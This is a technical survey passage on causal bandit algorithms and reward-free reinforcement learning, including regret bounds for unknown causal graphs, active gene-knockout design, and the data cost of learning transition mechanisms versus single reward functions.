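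A shorter list is safe only if the graph is right. If the graph omits a hidden common cause of the reward and a variable that affects the reward, the list can lose the best option. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) shows that a learner who has to find the graph must detect these hidden causes.

Extending the idea to several payoffs at once proved harder. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, found that a rule published in 2025 could list sets that are not optimal in any model with the given graph, and they give a corrected rule. They also show that comparing options in pairs can miss an option that is worse than a mixture of others. In their example, setting X to 0 yields payoffs of (0, 1), setting it to 1 yields (0.5, 0), and doing nothing yields (0.25, 0.25). Neither intervention is better than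 doing nothing on both payoffs, but choosing between them by coin toss yields (0.25, 0.5) on average, which matches doing nothing on the first payoff and beats it on the second. Their learning algorithm drops options that are worse than such mixtures, and its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### One cause with many settings

Knowing the graph doesn't always help, as Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026) show in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*. Suppose a single variable X with K settings affects the payoff, and the learner's beliefs about the settings are independent. Trying one setting then gives no evidence about the others, so the problem is an ordinary bandit with K arms. In the worst case, total regret over T trials is at least of order √(KT), whether or not the learner knows the graph.

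A learner has fifty interventions to choose from whether there is one cause with fifty settings or twenty-five causes with two settings each. In the second case, the parallel bandit, one round without intervening gives evidence about twenty-five of the interventions, compared with only one when there is a single cause. Any ordinary bandit problem fits the graph X → payoff, so no guarantee that covers every causal graph can improve on the ordinary one. A better guarantee needs an assumption about how much information the options share.

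Elahi and colleagues don't make such an assumption. Their learner knows the graph, which has no hidden common causes, and has to learn all the probabilities. Some variables, such as a patient's age, may be impossible to set. She updates her beliefs with the same kind of counts as the causal learner of Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues, but in each round she chooses so as to minimise

(expected regret)² / information gained about which option is best

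This can favour an intervention over observation, even though observation shows how the whole system naturally behaves. For instance, if X is rarely 0, setting it to 0 may reveal more about the best choice than observation would.

Total regret is guaranteed to be at most √(½ × number of options × H × T), where H measures her initial uncertainty about which option is best. Elahi and colleagues calculate this bound for a treatment when age affects both who gets it and how well they do. The options are to treat everyone, treat no one, or leave the choice of treatment as it is. If she starts with uniform beliefs about each probability, the graph implies that leaving the choice as it is has about an 8% chance of being best. This lowers H from 1.10 to 0.92 and the bound by 8.7%.

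In simulations of three small problems, this method and a causal version of Thompson sampling both had lower regret than algorithms that ignored the causal model. The guarantee doesn't account for most of what the learner gains by sharing results between options, so the simulations are the main evidence for that benefit.

### Choosing genes to knock out

Most tests of these methods use simulated data. Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models*, also used measurements from human melanoma cells. They aimed to find a gene knockout that moves the cells' average gene activity as close as possible to a target.

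In this model, each gene's activity is a weighted sum of its parents' activity plus noise. The shift a gene needs is its target level minus what its parents would contribute at their own target levels. If gene A affects gene B with strength b, and the targets are 1 for A and 2 for B, the learner should shift A by 1 and B by 2 − b, so she only needs to learn b. Arrows from genes with a target of zero don't matter. For each possible experiment, the method predicts the result and calculates how uncertain the learner would still be about each intervention's distance from the best one. It then picks the experiment that leaves the least uncertainty. In simulations with thirty variables, this worked better than trying to learn every arrow equally well.

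The test on cell data used 36 genes involved in immune response, and the target was the effect of knocking out one of them, CDH19. The data already existed, so each experiment meant drawing ten recorded cells with the chosen knockout. Over 50 runs, the method got closer to the target at every step than choosing knockouts at random or always choosing the one that currently looked best.

The theory behind the method assumes a known graph, linear effects and no hidden common causes. In the cell test, the researchers had to estimate the graph from unperturbed cells, and some knockouts hadn't clearly reduced the activity of their target gene. The method still worked, which is encouraging. But the strategy of choosing the best-looking knockout used the same causal model, and the test included no ordinary bandit algorithm. The test therefore supports choosing experiments for what they reveal, but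 it doesn't measure how much the graph itself helped. It also measured distance from a target, so its results don't translate directly into regret.

A later paper, *Active learning-guided mechanistic modeling reveals context-specific regulators of CXCL9 expression*, applies a similar cycle of predicting, testing and refitting to pancreatic cancer cells, with a more detailed model of how the genes interact. The researchers used synthetic data generated from a fitted model to compare ways of choosing experiments, so the model in that comparison had the right form by construction. According to *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, models of real cells are still limited in how well they predict untested interventions, because existing perturbation experiments cover few of the possible combinations of genes, doses and timings, and cover some tissues much better than others.

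## Regret bounds when the causal graph is unknown

The researchers who chose gene knockouts for melanoma cells estimated a causal graph from existing data before running their method. A learner without such data has to learn the graph through its own trials, and the trials that reveal the most about the graph may yield low rewards.

A decision-maker may not need to know the whole causal graph. If there are no hidden common causes and she can set every parent of the reward, no option beats setting the parents to their best values. Several algorithms therefore find the parents and then run a standard bandit algorithm on them. The usual choice is UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and picks the option with the highest score.

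### Finding the parents of the reward

Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure*, gave the first algorithm for unknown causal graphs with a better regret guarantee than an ordinary bandit algorithm. In each round, the learner can set one of n variables to one of K values, giving nK options. Only one variable directly affects the payoff. In the simplest version, the graph is a tree in which no variable has more than one parent. The learner knows from observational data which variables are linked, but not the direction of each link.

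The learner picks a variable X and sets it to each of its values several times. If the average reward changes, the reward's parent is X or something downstream of X. If it doesn't change, she can discard X and everything downstream of it. She also sees which of X's neighbours change, and in a tree this determines the direction of every arrow downstream of X.

The number of tests needed depends on their order. In a chain of 1,000 variables whose first variable is the reward's parent, a learner who works backwards from the last has to test them all. Lu and colleagues instead test a central variable, chosen so that no branch leading away from it contains more than half of the remaining candidates. About ten halvings are then enough for each stage of the search, although some halvings also require testing the central variable's children.

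After T rounds, total regret is at most of order

K × d × (log n)² × max(1/Δ², 1/ε²) + √(KT)

leaving out some logarithms. Here d is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. The other two symbols come from assumptions about the strength of effects. Each variable must be able to shift the probabilities of its children by more than ε, and each variable upstream of the reward's parent, as well as the parent itself, must be able to change the average payoff by at least Δ. An ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of order √(nKT), so in the long run the number of variables matters much less to a learner who searches for the parent.

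Lu and colleagues also prove that without either assumption, no algorithm can improve on order √(nKT) in the worst case. If effects can be arbitrarily weak, the learner can't tell linked variables from unlinked ones, and testing one of many unlinked variables gives no evidence about the rest.

The search takes many rounds even when both assumptions hold. With 1,000 binary variables that have at most three neighbours each, Δ and ε both equal to 0.1, and a 5% risk of error, the guarantee includes about 4.1 million rounds for the search. Ignoring constants, √(nKT) reaches 4.1 million only after about 8 billion rounds.

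*Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) drops the requirement that the learner know which variables are linked. Its algorithm, RAPS (randomized parent search), looks for the payoff's parent, the variable that directly affects it. RAPS picks a candidate at random, sets it to each of its values and records everything that changes. If the payoff changes, RAPS searches the variables downstream of the candidate, and if none of them is the parent, the candidate is. If the payoff stays the same, RAPS rules out the candidate and everything downstream of it.

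They derive the exact average number of variables that RAPS has to test. Each variable X contributes 1/s to this number, where s counts X itself and every variable that is upstream of either X or the reward's parent but not both (counting each variable as upstream of itself). With 1,000 variables, the average depends heavily on the graph:

| Graph | Variables tested on average |
|---|---|
| A chain that starts with the reward's parent | 8.5 |
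| No arrows between the variables | 500.5 |
| The reward's parent directly causes the other 999, and there are no other arrows | 1,000 |

In the last case, if the learner tests the true parent first, she sees all the other variables change along with the payoff and has to rule them out one by one. Konobeev and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for any method that sets one variable at a time.

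When the reward has several parents, RAPS finds them one at a time. If P₁ affects P₂ and both directly affect the reward, RAPS finds P₂ first, then holds it fixed to test whether P₁ also affects the reward directly. The bound on regret from the search grows by a factor of K with each extra parent, because the learner may have to try every combination of values for the parents already found. The bound also grows with 1/Δ² and 1/ε², and Konobeev and colleagues call this dependence their main limitation. They suggest that a learner might do better by favouring high-reward options during the search.

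### Which hidden causes the learner must find

Lee and Bareinboim showed with examples that intervening on the reward's parents can be a mistake when there are hidden common causes. A learner who doesn't know the graph therefore has to find some of these causes to get the right list of possibly optimal intervention sets.

In *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu work out which hidden common causes the learner needs to find. She needs all those that the reward shares with variables upstream of it, and whether she needs any others depends on the graph. In one of their examples with three variables, the correct graph gives five possibly optimal sets of variables to intervene on. If she overlooks the hidden cause shared by V₂ and the reward, only three of these sets are left. If she overlooks the one shared by V₁ and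 V₂, four are left, but overlooking the one shared by V₁ and V₃ changes nothing.

To test whether two variables share a hidden cause, the learner holds their other parents fixed and observes the second variable both when the first takes a value by itself and when she sets it to that value. If the second variable behaves differently in the two cases, they share a hidden cause. She first tests the reward with each variable upstream of it, then tests only the other pairs that could change her list. Suppose the reward has ten parents with no arrows between them. If none of them shares a hidden cause with the reward, or all of them do, ten tests are enough. If the reward shares one with V₁, V₁ shares another with V₂, and so on through V₁₀, she has to test all 55 pairs.

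The number of rounds this search needs grows polynomially with the number of variables, but the number of possibly optimal sets can grow exponentially. In simulations with 10, 15 and 20 variables, the partial search had lower regret than a search for every hidden cause, though its advantage shrank as hidden causes became more common. The runs lasted on the order of 100 million rounds because the researchers allowed for effects as small as 0.01. The bandit phase converged much faster than the search.

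### What linear effects add

If the learner knows the form of the causal effects, she can use evidence about one option to evaluate others much more effectively. In *Linear Causal Bandits*, Yan and Tajer (2024) assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. Their interventions are "soft", so the learner switches a variable to a second set of weights instead of fixing its value. With 20 variables, there are about a million (2²⁰) combinations of switches. But if no variable has more than three parents, the average payoffs of all these combinations depend on at most 120 weights.

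Knowing the reward's parents isn't enough here, because a variable still responds to its own parents after a soft intervention. The learner therefore estimates the parents of every variable. She switches each variable on its own to see what is downstream of it, then uses lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, to choose the parents from the variables upstream. Her regret is at most of order

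(κd)^(L − ½) × √T + d + RN

where N is the number of variables, d the largest number of parents, L the number of arrows in the longest causal path, and R a measure of how hard it is to detect an intervention's effects. The number of variables appears only in a term that doesn't grow with time.

The factor κ limits how many false parents the lasso step may include. If the learner knows the graph, the regret bound is d^(L − ½) × √T. Yan and Tajer define κ to be at least 9, so when the longest path has three arrows, the bound for an unknown graph is at least 9^2.5 = 243 times larger. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order d^(L − 3/2) × √T, even with a known graph. These bounds all grow with √T, but they leave a wide range for how much knowing the graph reduces regret.

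*Causal Bandit over Unknown Graphs* (Zhao and Zhou, 2025) uses observational data to reduce the number of experiments. Its models are linear with Gaussian noise, and the learner can set one variable to 1 or −1. The best variable to set may not be a parent of the reward. For example, if each unit of X raises A by three units and each unit of A raises the reward by one, then setting X to 1 adds 3 to the expected reward, while setting A to 1 adds only 1.

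The learner therefore estimates each variable's total effect on the payoff. She can do this from observational data with a regression that has the right controls, much as Cheryl could use her blood tests to control for her potassium deficiency. The learner doesn't know the graph, so she finds the right controls by comparing each regression with her experimental results and keeping the sets of controls for which the two agree.

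If she starts with enough observational data and there are no hidden common causes, her regret is at most of order √(T log T / s), where s is the number of samples she gets per round, observational and experimental together. An ordinary bandit algorithm that got s experimental samples per round would have a bound √K times larger for K options, or ten times larger for 100 options. With hidden common causes, some variables may have no valid controls. If there are K₁ such variables and she gets e experimental samples per round, the bound increases by a term of order √(K₁ T log T / e). In simulations without hidden causes, Zhao and Zhou report lower regret than with UCB or the tree-based search of Lu and colleagues.

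### When the best option conceals the cause

All these learners use trials to find part of the graph. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) prove in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* that even finding the reward's parents can conflict with earning a high reward.

A small case of their construction works like a panel of eight switches that are all off at the start of each round. One is a master switch that turns on the other seven. Exactly one of the eight powers a machine, which gives an average reward of 1 unit per round when it runs and 0 when it doesn't. The learner can set one switch per round. If she turns on the master switch, the machine runs no matter which switch powers it, so she earns the maximum average reward but learns nothing about which switch that is. To find out, she has to turn on the other switches one at a time. If the master switch powers the machine,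 the machine stays off during these tests, and she loses an average of 1 unit in each.

In the general version, the reward has k parents and the learner can set k variables at once. All of the first k variables must be on to turn on the others. The payoff is high only when all of the reward's parents are on, and any k variables could be the parents.

We can use the proof to calculate how much the learner loses while identifying the right switch. The payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 1, so each test of a switch provides half a nat of evidence. Suppose she wants at most a probability δ of naming the wrong switch, whichever one powers the machine. If the master switch powers it, she has to test each of the other seven at least 2 ln(1/(4δ)) times on average. For a 1% risk of error, that means at least 6.4 tests per switch and a total loss of at least about 45 units. For a 0.1% risk, the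 minimum loss is about 77 units.

By the trade-off theorem, if the risk of error falls as fast as e^(−T^α), up to constants, where T is the length of the run, then worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^α. A learner who tries every option equally often can identify the parents with a risk of error that falls exponentially with T. But her regret grows in proportion to T, as does the regret of any other learner whose risk falls as fast.

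The conflict is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The learner loses the 45 units only once, however long the run. If she uses about √T rounds for tests, her risk falls roughly as e^(−√T) and her regret is of order √T, which is unavoidable in the worst case for bandit problems anyway. But she can't become certain at the fastest possible rate and still keep her regret low. Shahverdikondori and colleagues point out that recommending a good option at the end of a run involves no such conflict, since algorithms with the best total regret can also achieve the best simple regret, up to constant factors.

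They also describe their construction as intentionally degenerate. Suppose the seven other switches each failed to come on 5% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds with the master switch on, each would be off about 500 times. By seeing whether the machine kept running in those rounds, the learner would find out which switch matters without extra regret. Shahverdikondori and colleagues expect the trade-off to be weaker in cases like this.

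### Choosing options at random

One proposed algorithm draws a random list of options, runs UCB on the list and ignores everything else, without trying to find the reward's parents. This can work because many options are equally good. If there are no hidden common causes, any option that sets the reward's parents to their best values is optimal, whatever it does to the other variables.

If a learner sets three of eight variables at once, and each variable has three possible values, there are 56 ways to choose the variables and 27 ways to set them, for a total of 1,512 options. If one of the eight variables is the reward's parent, 3/8 of the options set it, and a third of those give it its best value, so one option in eight is optimal.

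The algorithm draws enough options to keep the chance of missing all the optimal ones below 1/√T. If a share α of the options is optimal, (1/α) × ln √T draws are enough. For α = 1/8 and T = 10,000, this is 8 × 4.6, or about 37 draws, which leaves about a 0.7% chance that none is optimal. UCB's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of options, so cutting the list from 1,512 to 37 lowers the bound by a factor of about 6.4.

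In general, let each of n variables have ℓ values, let the reward have k parents, and let the learner set m variables at once, with m at least k. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k variables from n. The share of optimal options is at least C(m, k) / (ℓᵏ × C(n, k)), and regret is at most of order

√( T × ℓᵏ × C(n, k) / C(m, k) )

leaving out logarithms. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this, again up to logarithms, if the number of values is large enough relative to the number of parents. With two-valued variables, the bounds can differ by a factor of up to 2^(k/2).

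The lower bound holds even for a learner who knows every arrow between the variables but doesn't know which ones are the reward's parents, so knowing those arrows doesn't improve what she can guarantee in the worst case. If she can set all n variables at once, the two binomial terms cancel and the bound becomes √(Tℓᵏ), the same as for a learner who knows the parents. For example, with ten two-valued variables and two parents, one in four of the 1,024 complete settings is optimal. A learner who knew the parents would be hardly better off, because she would choose among four settings, one of them optimal.

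If the learner can set fewer variables than the reward has parents, any option could be the unique best one. In the worst case, she can do no better than run UCB on all the options, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that is small when variables have many values.

Choosing options at random doesn't always give the shortest list. In the example with eight variables, a learner who knows there is only one parent could list the 24 options that set a single variable, one of which is certain to be optimal. The random list becomes shorter when she can set more variables at once. If she can set six at a time, a quarter of the 20,412 options are optimal, and 19 random ones are enough.

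### When the number of parents is unknown

The right length for the list depends heavily on how many parents the reward has. For eight variables with three values, three set at once, and 10,000 rounds:

| Parents of the reward | Share of options that are optimal | Options the algorithm draws | Chance that 37 random options include an optimal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 37 | 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 84 | 387 | 36% |
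| 3 | 1 in 1,512 | all 1,512 | 2% |

A learner who assumes one parent will probably miss the best option if there are two, while one who assumes three wastes many rounds if there is only one. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this problem entirely. When the learner can set every variable, the product of her worst-case regret with k₁ parents and her worst-case regret with a larger number k₂ is at least of order T × ℓ^k₂. If she gets the best possible rate for one parent, √(Tℓ), then her regret with two parents is at least of order ℓ^1.5 × √T. A learner who knew there were two could achieve ℓ × √T, so with nine values per variable (ℓ = 9), not knowing the number of parents makes regret about three times as large.

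Their second algorithm deals with this by working in phases. Each phase draws half as many new options as the one before and lasts twice as long. In the example, the first phase tries 128 random options for 2,048 rounds, the second tries 64 for 4,096 rounds, and the third tries 32 for the remaining 3,856. Each later phase also includes one extra option for every earlier phase. Choosing that option repeats a randomly chosen decision from the earlier phase. If an early phase found a good option, the algorithm can fall back on it later, even if the later, shorter lists are worse.

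If the learner can set every variable, this algorithm is Pareto optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no algorithm has a better rate for one number of parents without a worse rate for another. If she can set only m of the n variables, the algorithm's regret bound may be too large by a factor of up to n/m when there is more than one parent.

### How the algorithms compare in simulations

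Shahverdikondori and colleagues ran 100 simulations of the example with eight variables and one parent on random causal graphs, each lasting 10,000 rounds. They compared their two algorithms with RAPS followed by UCB, and with UCB alone on the full list of options. Both of their algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of these baselines, whether the learner set three variables at once or six. They chose a single parent to favour RAPS, which has to repeat its search for each parent. They left RAPS out of the runs with more parents because its regret became prohibitively high.

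Part of this gap exists because the conditions suit the baselines badly. UCB normally begins by trying every option once. When each option sets three variables, this takes 1,512 of the 10,000 rounds. When each sets six, it would take 20,412 rounds, so UCB never finishes trying them all. The comparison didn't include UCB on the 24 options that set a single variable, which would have been a harder test.

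The simulated algorithms also differ from the ones in the proofs. They count each round as a trial of every option that matches the observed values, including those of variables that nobody set. This treats observed values as if they had been set, which can go wrong if one variable affects both the payoff and another variable. Shahverdikondori and colleagues found that it helped on average in random graphs, but they warn that it may cause high regret in some cases. In further runs with ten two-valued variables, eight set at once, and one to eight parents, regret generally rose with the number of parents, but their algorithms still did better than UCB.

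### When finding the graph still pays

Comparing the regret bounds suggests that knowing the reward's parents could reduce a learner's regret by a factor of about √(C(n, k) / C(m, k)), where n is the number of variables, k is the number of parents and m is the number of variables she can set at once. This factor is about 1.6 with eight variables, one parent and three set at once, and about 400 with 100 variables, three parents and three set at once. In the worst case, a learner who doesn't know the parents can't get this gain by searching for them, but real problems may be easier.

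When the learner sets one variable at a time and the reward has one parent, the worst-case regret bounds of Lu and colleagues and of Shahverdikondori and colleagues both grow with √n. The tree search of Lu and colleagues avoids this growth under the assumption that no relevant effect is too weak to detect. The search reduces total regret when effects are strong, each test rules out many variables, and the run is long enough to make up for the regret incurred while searching. Shahverdikondori and colleagues suggest that future work should look for realistic assumptions about probabilities, since knowing the graph's arrows alone does so little to improve the worst-case bound.

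Hidden common causes are another reason to learn more about the graph. The random lists contain only options that set the maximum number of variables allowed, which is safe when there are no hidden common causes. When there are, the best plan may leave some variables alone, and the lists can miss it. The results for random lists also apply only to interventions that fix a variable's value, and may not carry over to soft interventions like those of Yan and Tajer.

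As in the vaccine problem, knowing the mechanism can also help later, when the options change. If the master switch breaks, a learner who has already spent the 45 units probably knows which of the other switches, if any, will run the machine.

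## What it costs to learn the mechanism instead of one set of payoffs

Knowing the mechanism also helps when a learner's utilities change, as they do in the vaccine problem when gene A becomes worthless. The question is how many extra trials she needs to learn the probability of each outcome under each option instead of one set of average payoffs.

### One choice among several options

Suppose there are K options and m possible outcomes, with utilities between 0 and 1. The learner tries each option n times and wants to estimate every expected payoff to within ε. If she succeeds, the option she rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

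For one option and one known utility, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on averages) puts the probability of a larger error at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). Adding this up over K options and allowing a total failure probability of δ gives

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

With ten options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 300 trials per option. If she has N utilities instead of one, she has KN averages to estimate accurately, so KN replaces K in the formula. Twenty utilities require 450 trials per option, and a million require about 990. She doesn't need to know the utilities during the trials if she records the outcomes, but nobody may choose the utilities after looking at her data.

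If someone may do that, she has to guard against the utility that makes her estimates look worst. Let p(c) be the true probability of outcome c under some option and p̂(c) its frequency in her trials. Her error in the expected payoff is

Σ (p̂(c) − p(c)) × u(c)

This error is largest when u(c) is 1 for every outcome whose probability she has overestimated and 0 for every other. It then equals the total amount by which she overestimated. Her overestimates and underestimates have the same total, so this is ½ Σ |p̂(c) − p(c)|, the total variation distance between the two distributions. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) measures accuracy by this distance for the same reason, since it bounds the error in the average of every function with values between 0 and 1.

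The two models of substance L show how much the choice of utility matters. On a scale where 200 units of vaccine count as 1, the expected payoffs of L under the chain and common-cause models differ by only 0.006. But if someone wants the two genes to be in the same state, both active or both inactive, L achieves this with probability 0.8125 in the chain model and 0.545 in the common-cause model. The difference, 0.2675, is the total variation distance between the models, so no other utility separates them further.

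Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, shows that the distance between the observed frequencies and the truth is on average at most ½√(m/n). With 100 outcomes, 2,500 trials per option bring this down to 0.1. That figure is an average over repetitions of the experiment, whereas the 300 and 450 above limit the chance of failure. For a like-for-like comparison, one can use another of Canonne's proofs. The worst utility always amounts to betting on some set of outcomes, and there are 2ᵐ sets, so

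n ≥ (m ln 2 + ln(K/δ)) / (2ε²)

trials are enough to get every option right for every utility.

| What the learner wants to get right to within 0.1 | Trials per option |
|---|---|
| One known utility | 300 |
| 20 utilities | 450 |
| A million utilities | 990 |
| Every utility, on average | 2,500 |
| Every utility, with 95% probability | 3,730 |

These numbers are sufficient, but a careful learner might need somewhat fewer trials. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives a formula for the best possible method's average distance in the worst case, which is about ½√(2(m − 1)/(πn)) when n is large. Reducing this to 0.1 takes about 1,600 trials, so 2,500 is fairly close to the minimum, and under any method the number of trials needed grows in proportion to m.

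The extra trials are needed to reduce many small errors in the estimated probabilities. If all 100 outcomes are equally likely, each occurs about three times in 300 trials, so the observed frequencies are only rough estimates. Most of these errors cancel in the expected value of a utility fixed in advance. The worst-case utility is 1 for every overestimated outcome and 0 for the rest, so the error in its expected value is the sum of all the overestimates, about 0.22 on average.

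A learner who records outcomes does as well on her current utility as one who records only payoffs, because averaging u(c) over the observed frequencies gives exactly the average payoff. After 300 trials, she also has usable estimates for most other utilities. She needs more trials only if she requires accurate estimates for all of them.

Often she can rule out most utilities in advance. Suppose she knows how the outcomes rank from worst to best but not how much better each is than the last. Any utility that fits this ranking is a mixture of bets that the outcome will have at least a given rank. Canonne's note includes an inequality by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz that covers all these bets at once, with the same error probability that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one bet. So 300 trials per option are again enough, however many outcomes there are.

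A causal graph can help too, by reducing the number of probabilities the learner has to estimate. Ten genes that are each active or inactive have 1,024 possible outcomes, which leaves 1,023 probabilities to estimate for each option. If the genes form a known chain, she needs only 19 per option, one for the first gene and two for each of the others. Options that act only on the first gene share 18 of these, so she can estimate those 18 from the pooled results of all such options.

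### Sequences of choices

In a Markov decision process, a learner makes H choices in a row, which make up one episode. At each step she is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step. Here the mechanism is the transition probabilities, and "reward function" means the utility of what happens, its second sense.

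Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split the learner's task into two phases. In the first, she runs episodes and sees states but no rewards. In the second, someone gives her a reward function, possibly one designed to exploit gaps in her data, and she must compute a policy within ε of the best without running more episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of researchers reanalysing a clinical trial's data for an endpoint that nobody had specified when the trial began.

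The algorithm of Jin and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each state and step, pretend that reaching that state at that step pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Run a standard learning algorithm on this invented reward to find policies that often get there.
2. Pick repeatedly from all these policies at random, run them and record what happens.
3. Estimate each transition probability by counting.
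4. When the real reward function arrives, compute the best policy for the estimated probabilities.

Some states are hard to reach under any policy. The learner can't collect much data on them, but she doesn't need to, because they contribute little to any policy's payoff.

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed is at most of order H⁵S²A/ε², leaving out logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than order H²S²A/ε² episodes. Later work closed this gap for problems in which the transition probabilities can change from step to step. Ménard and others published an algorithm in 2021 that achieves a rate of order H³S²A/ε², and Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved a lower bound of the same order in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*.

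A learner with one known reward function needs only on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every reward function takes S times as many.

Jin and colleagues trace the extra factor to a problem with a single choice. From one starting state, each action leads to one of many other states, all about equally likely. If any of those states might turn out to be valuable, the learner has to know each action's whole distribution over them. This is the one-step problem with S outcomes in place of m, and it takes order S/ε² trials per action. Adding a branching path that leads to many such starting states multiplies the total by another factor of S. With a single reward function, each next state has one value, the most the learner can expect to earn from there, so she needs only the average of that value for each state and action.

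Ridel and Cohen got their additional factor of H by letting the learner wait before she leaves and making the transition probabilities depend on when she leaves. Some reward functions reward leaving at one particular time, so she has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each departure time.

### A limited list of reward functions

A learner may also face a limited list of reward functions, rather than just one or all possible ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward-agnostic exploration when the learner sees the list only after exploring. If the list is no longer than some fixed power of S, A and H, and ε is small enough, their algorithm needs order H³SA/ε² episodes, the same order as for one reward function.

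The proviso is severe because their full bound also contains a term of order S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε. With 100 states, ten actions and 20 steps, this term stops dominating only when ε falls below about 10⁻¹³. Ridel and Cohen reduce the term to S²AH⁴/ε, which raises the threshold to 0.0005. But for a learner who would accept ε = 1, or 5% of the largest possible total reward, the guarantee for a short list of reward functions is still worse than the guarantee for every reward function. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra term alone requires 16 billion episodes at that accuracy, while learning the mechanism for every reward function takes 800 million.

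In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) remove the extra term for a learner who knows all M reward functions while she explores. Her algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well her policies do on each reward function, and it spends more episodes on the functions whose two estimates are far apart. It needs order H³SA × log M/ε² episodes. In the example, twenty reward functions take about 24 million episodes, while twenty separate runs of 8 million each would take 160 million.

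Both the logarithm and the point at which it stops mattering match the one-step formula. Chen and Zhang's lower bound contains the smaller of S and log M, so with 100 states the list would need around e¹⁰⁰ reward functions before preparing for every possible reward function took no more data than preparing for the list. Zhang, Ma and Singla had already proved in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable when the learner must also estimate the rewards from samples.

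### When the gap disappears

Learning the mechanism takes many episodes even when the episode length H barely matters. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) assume that an episode's total reward is at most 1 and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The learner then needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes. This number depends on H only through logarithms, but it still grows with the square of the number of states S.

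The need for extra episodes to learn the mechanism can disappear if states resemble one another. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study linear models, in which each pair of state and action has d known features and the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of those features. Their algorithm needs order d²H⁵/ε² episodes to learn enough for every such reward function. They also prove that a learner who knows her one reward function from the start needs at least order d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. Both bounds grow as d², but they differ by a factor of H³, which Wagenmaker and colleagues suspect is an artefact of the proofs.

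The hard case behind the lower bound shows why knowing the reward doesn't help. The options are all the points on a sphere in d dimensions, and an option's average payoff is a weighted sum of its coordinates. To find the best point, the learner has to estimate all d weights, so she can't ignore any of them.

This result doesn't reduce the data needed for the earlier problems. A process with S unrelated states is a linear model with d = SA, so d² is S²A², which is more than either of the rates above. The result means that the hardest linear problems already require as much data for one reward function as for all of them. The form of linearity also matters. Wang (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gives an exponential lower bound on the data needed for reward-free learning when only the value of each action under the best policy is linear in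 the features.

### Learning utilities from a known mechanism

A learner may instead know the mechanism but not the utilities. The utilities are usually the easier part to learn if she sees the reward at each step. Jin and colleagues point out that a learner who has visited every important state and action often enough to estimate the transitions has also seen enough to learn the rewards.

Learning the utilities is harder when they belong to someone else and can only be inferred from that person's choices. For example, a doctor may know the probability of death, survival with side effects and full recovery under each treatment, and want to know how her patient values these outcomes. Doubling all the patient's utilities, or adding 10 to each, would leave every choice the same. The doctor therefore can't identify the scale or origin of the utilities from the patient's choices, and can set death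 at 0 and full recovery at 1.

To find the one remaining number, the utility of surviving with side effects, the doctor can ask whether the patient would prefer the side effects for certain or a gamble that gives full recovery with probability p and death otherwise. If the patient is indifferent at p = 0.8, that utility is 0.8. If the patient answers consistently, the doctor can find the number to within one percentage point in seven questions by halving the remaining range of p each time.

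Ordinary choices reveal much less. Suppose someone who believes the chain model chooses L over W. Her expected payoff is 0.75 times the value of gene A plus 0.5625 times the value of gene B from L, and 0.75 times the value of B from W. Her choice shows only that A is worth more than a quarter as much as B to her. If she believes the common-cause model, the same choice shows that A is worth more than about 15% as much. An observer who is wrong about her beliefs will draw the wrong conclusion about her utilities. If all outcomes were worth the same to her, any choice would be optimal.

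Sequences of choices add another ambiguity, called reward shaping. If we assign each state s a number Φ(s) and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, the additions over a whole episode sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If every episode ends in the same state, all policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Two women are walking east to the same house, three blocks away. The first dislikes every block equally, with a penalty of 1 per block. The second doesn't mind blocks that bring her closer to home but dislikes those that take her further away, with a penalty of 2 each. Their total penalties differ by exactly 3 on every route home, so they always choose the same route. An observer can't tell which woman has which preferences by watching them walk home, no matter how often they watch.

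The ambiguity is harmless if the observer assigns costs to changes in position, because the two women would also agree about any new route. It leads to wrong predictions if he assigns costs to actions, with 0 for walking east and 2 for walking west. Those costs fit everything he has seen, but if a fence goes up across the road, he will predict that the woman keeps walking into it, because walking east still has a cost of 0.

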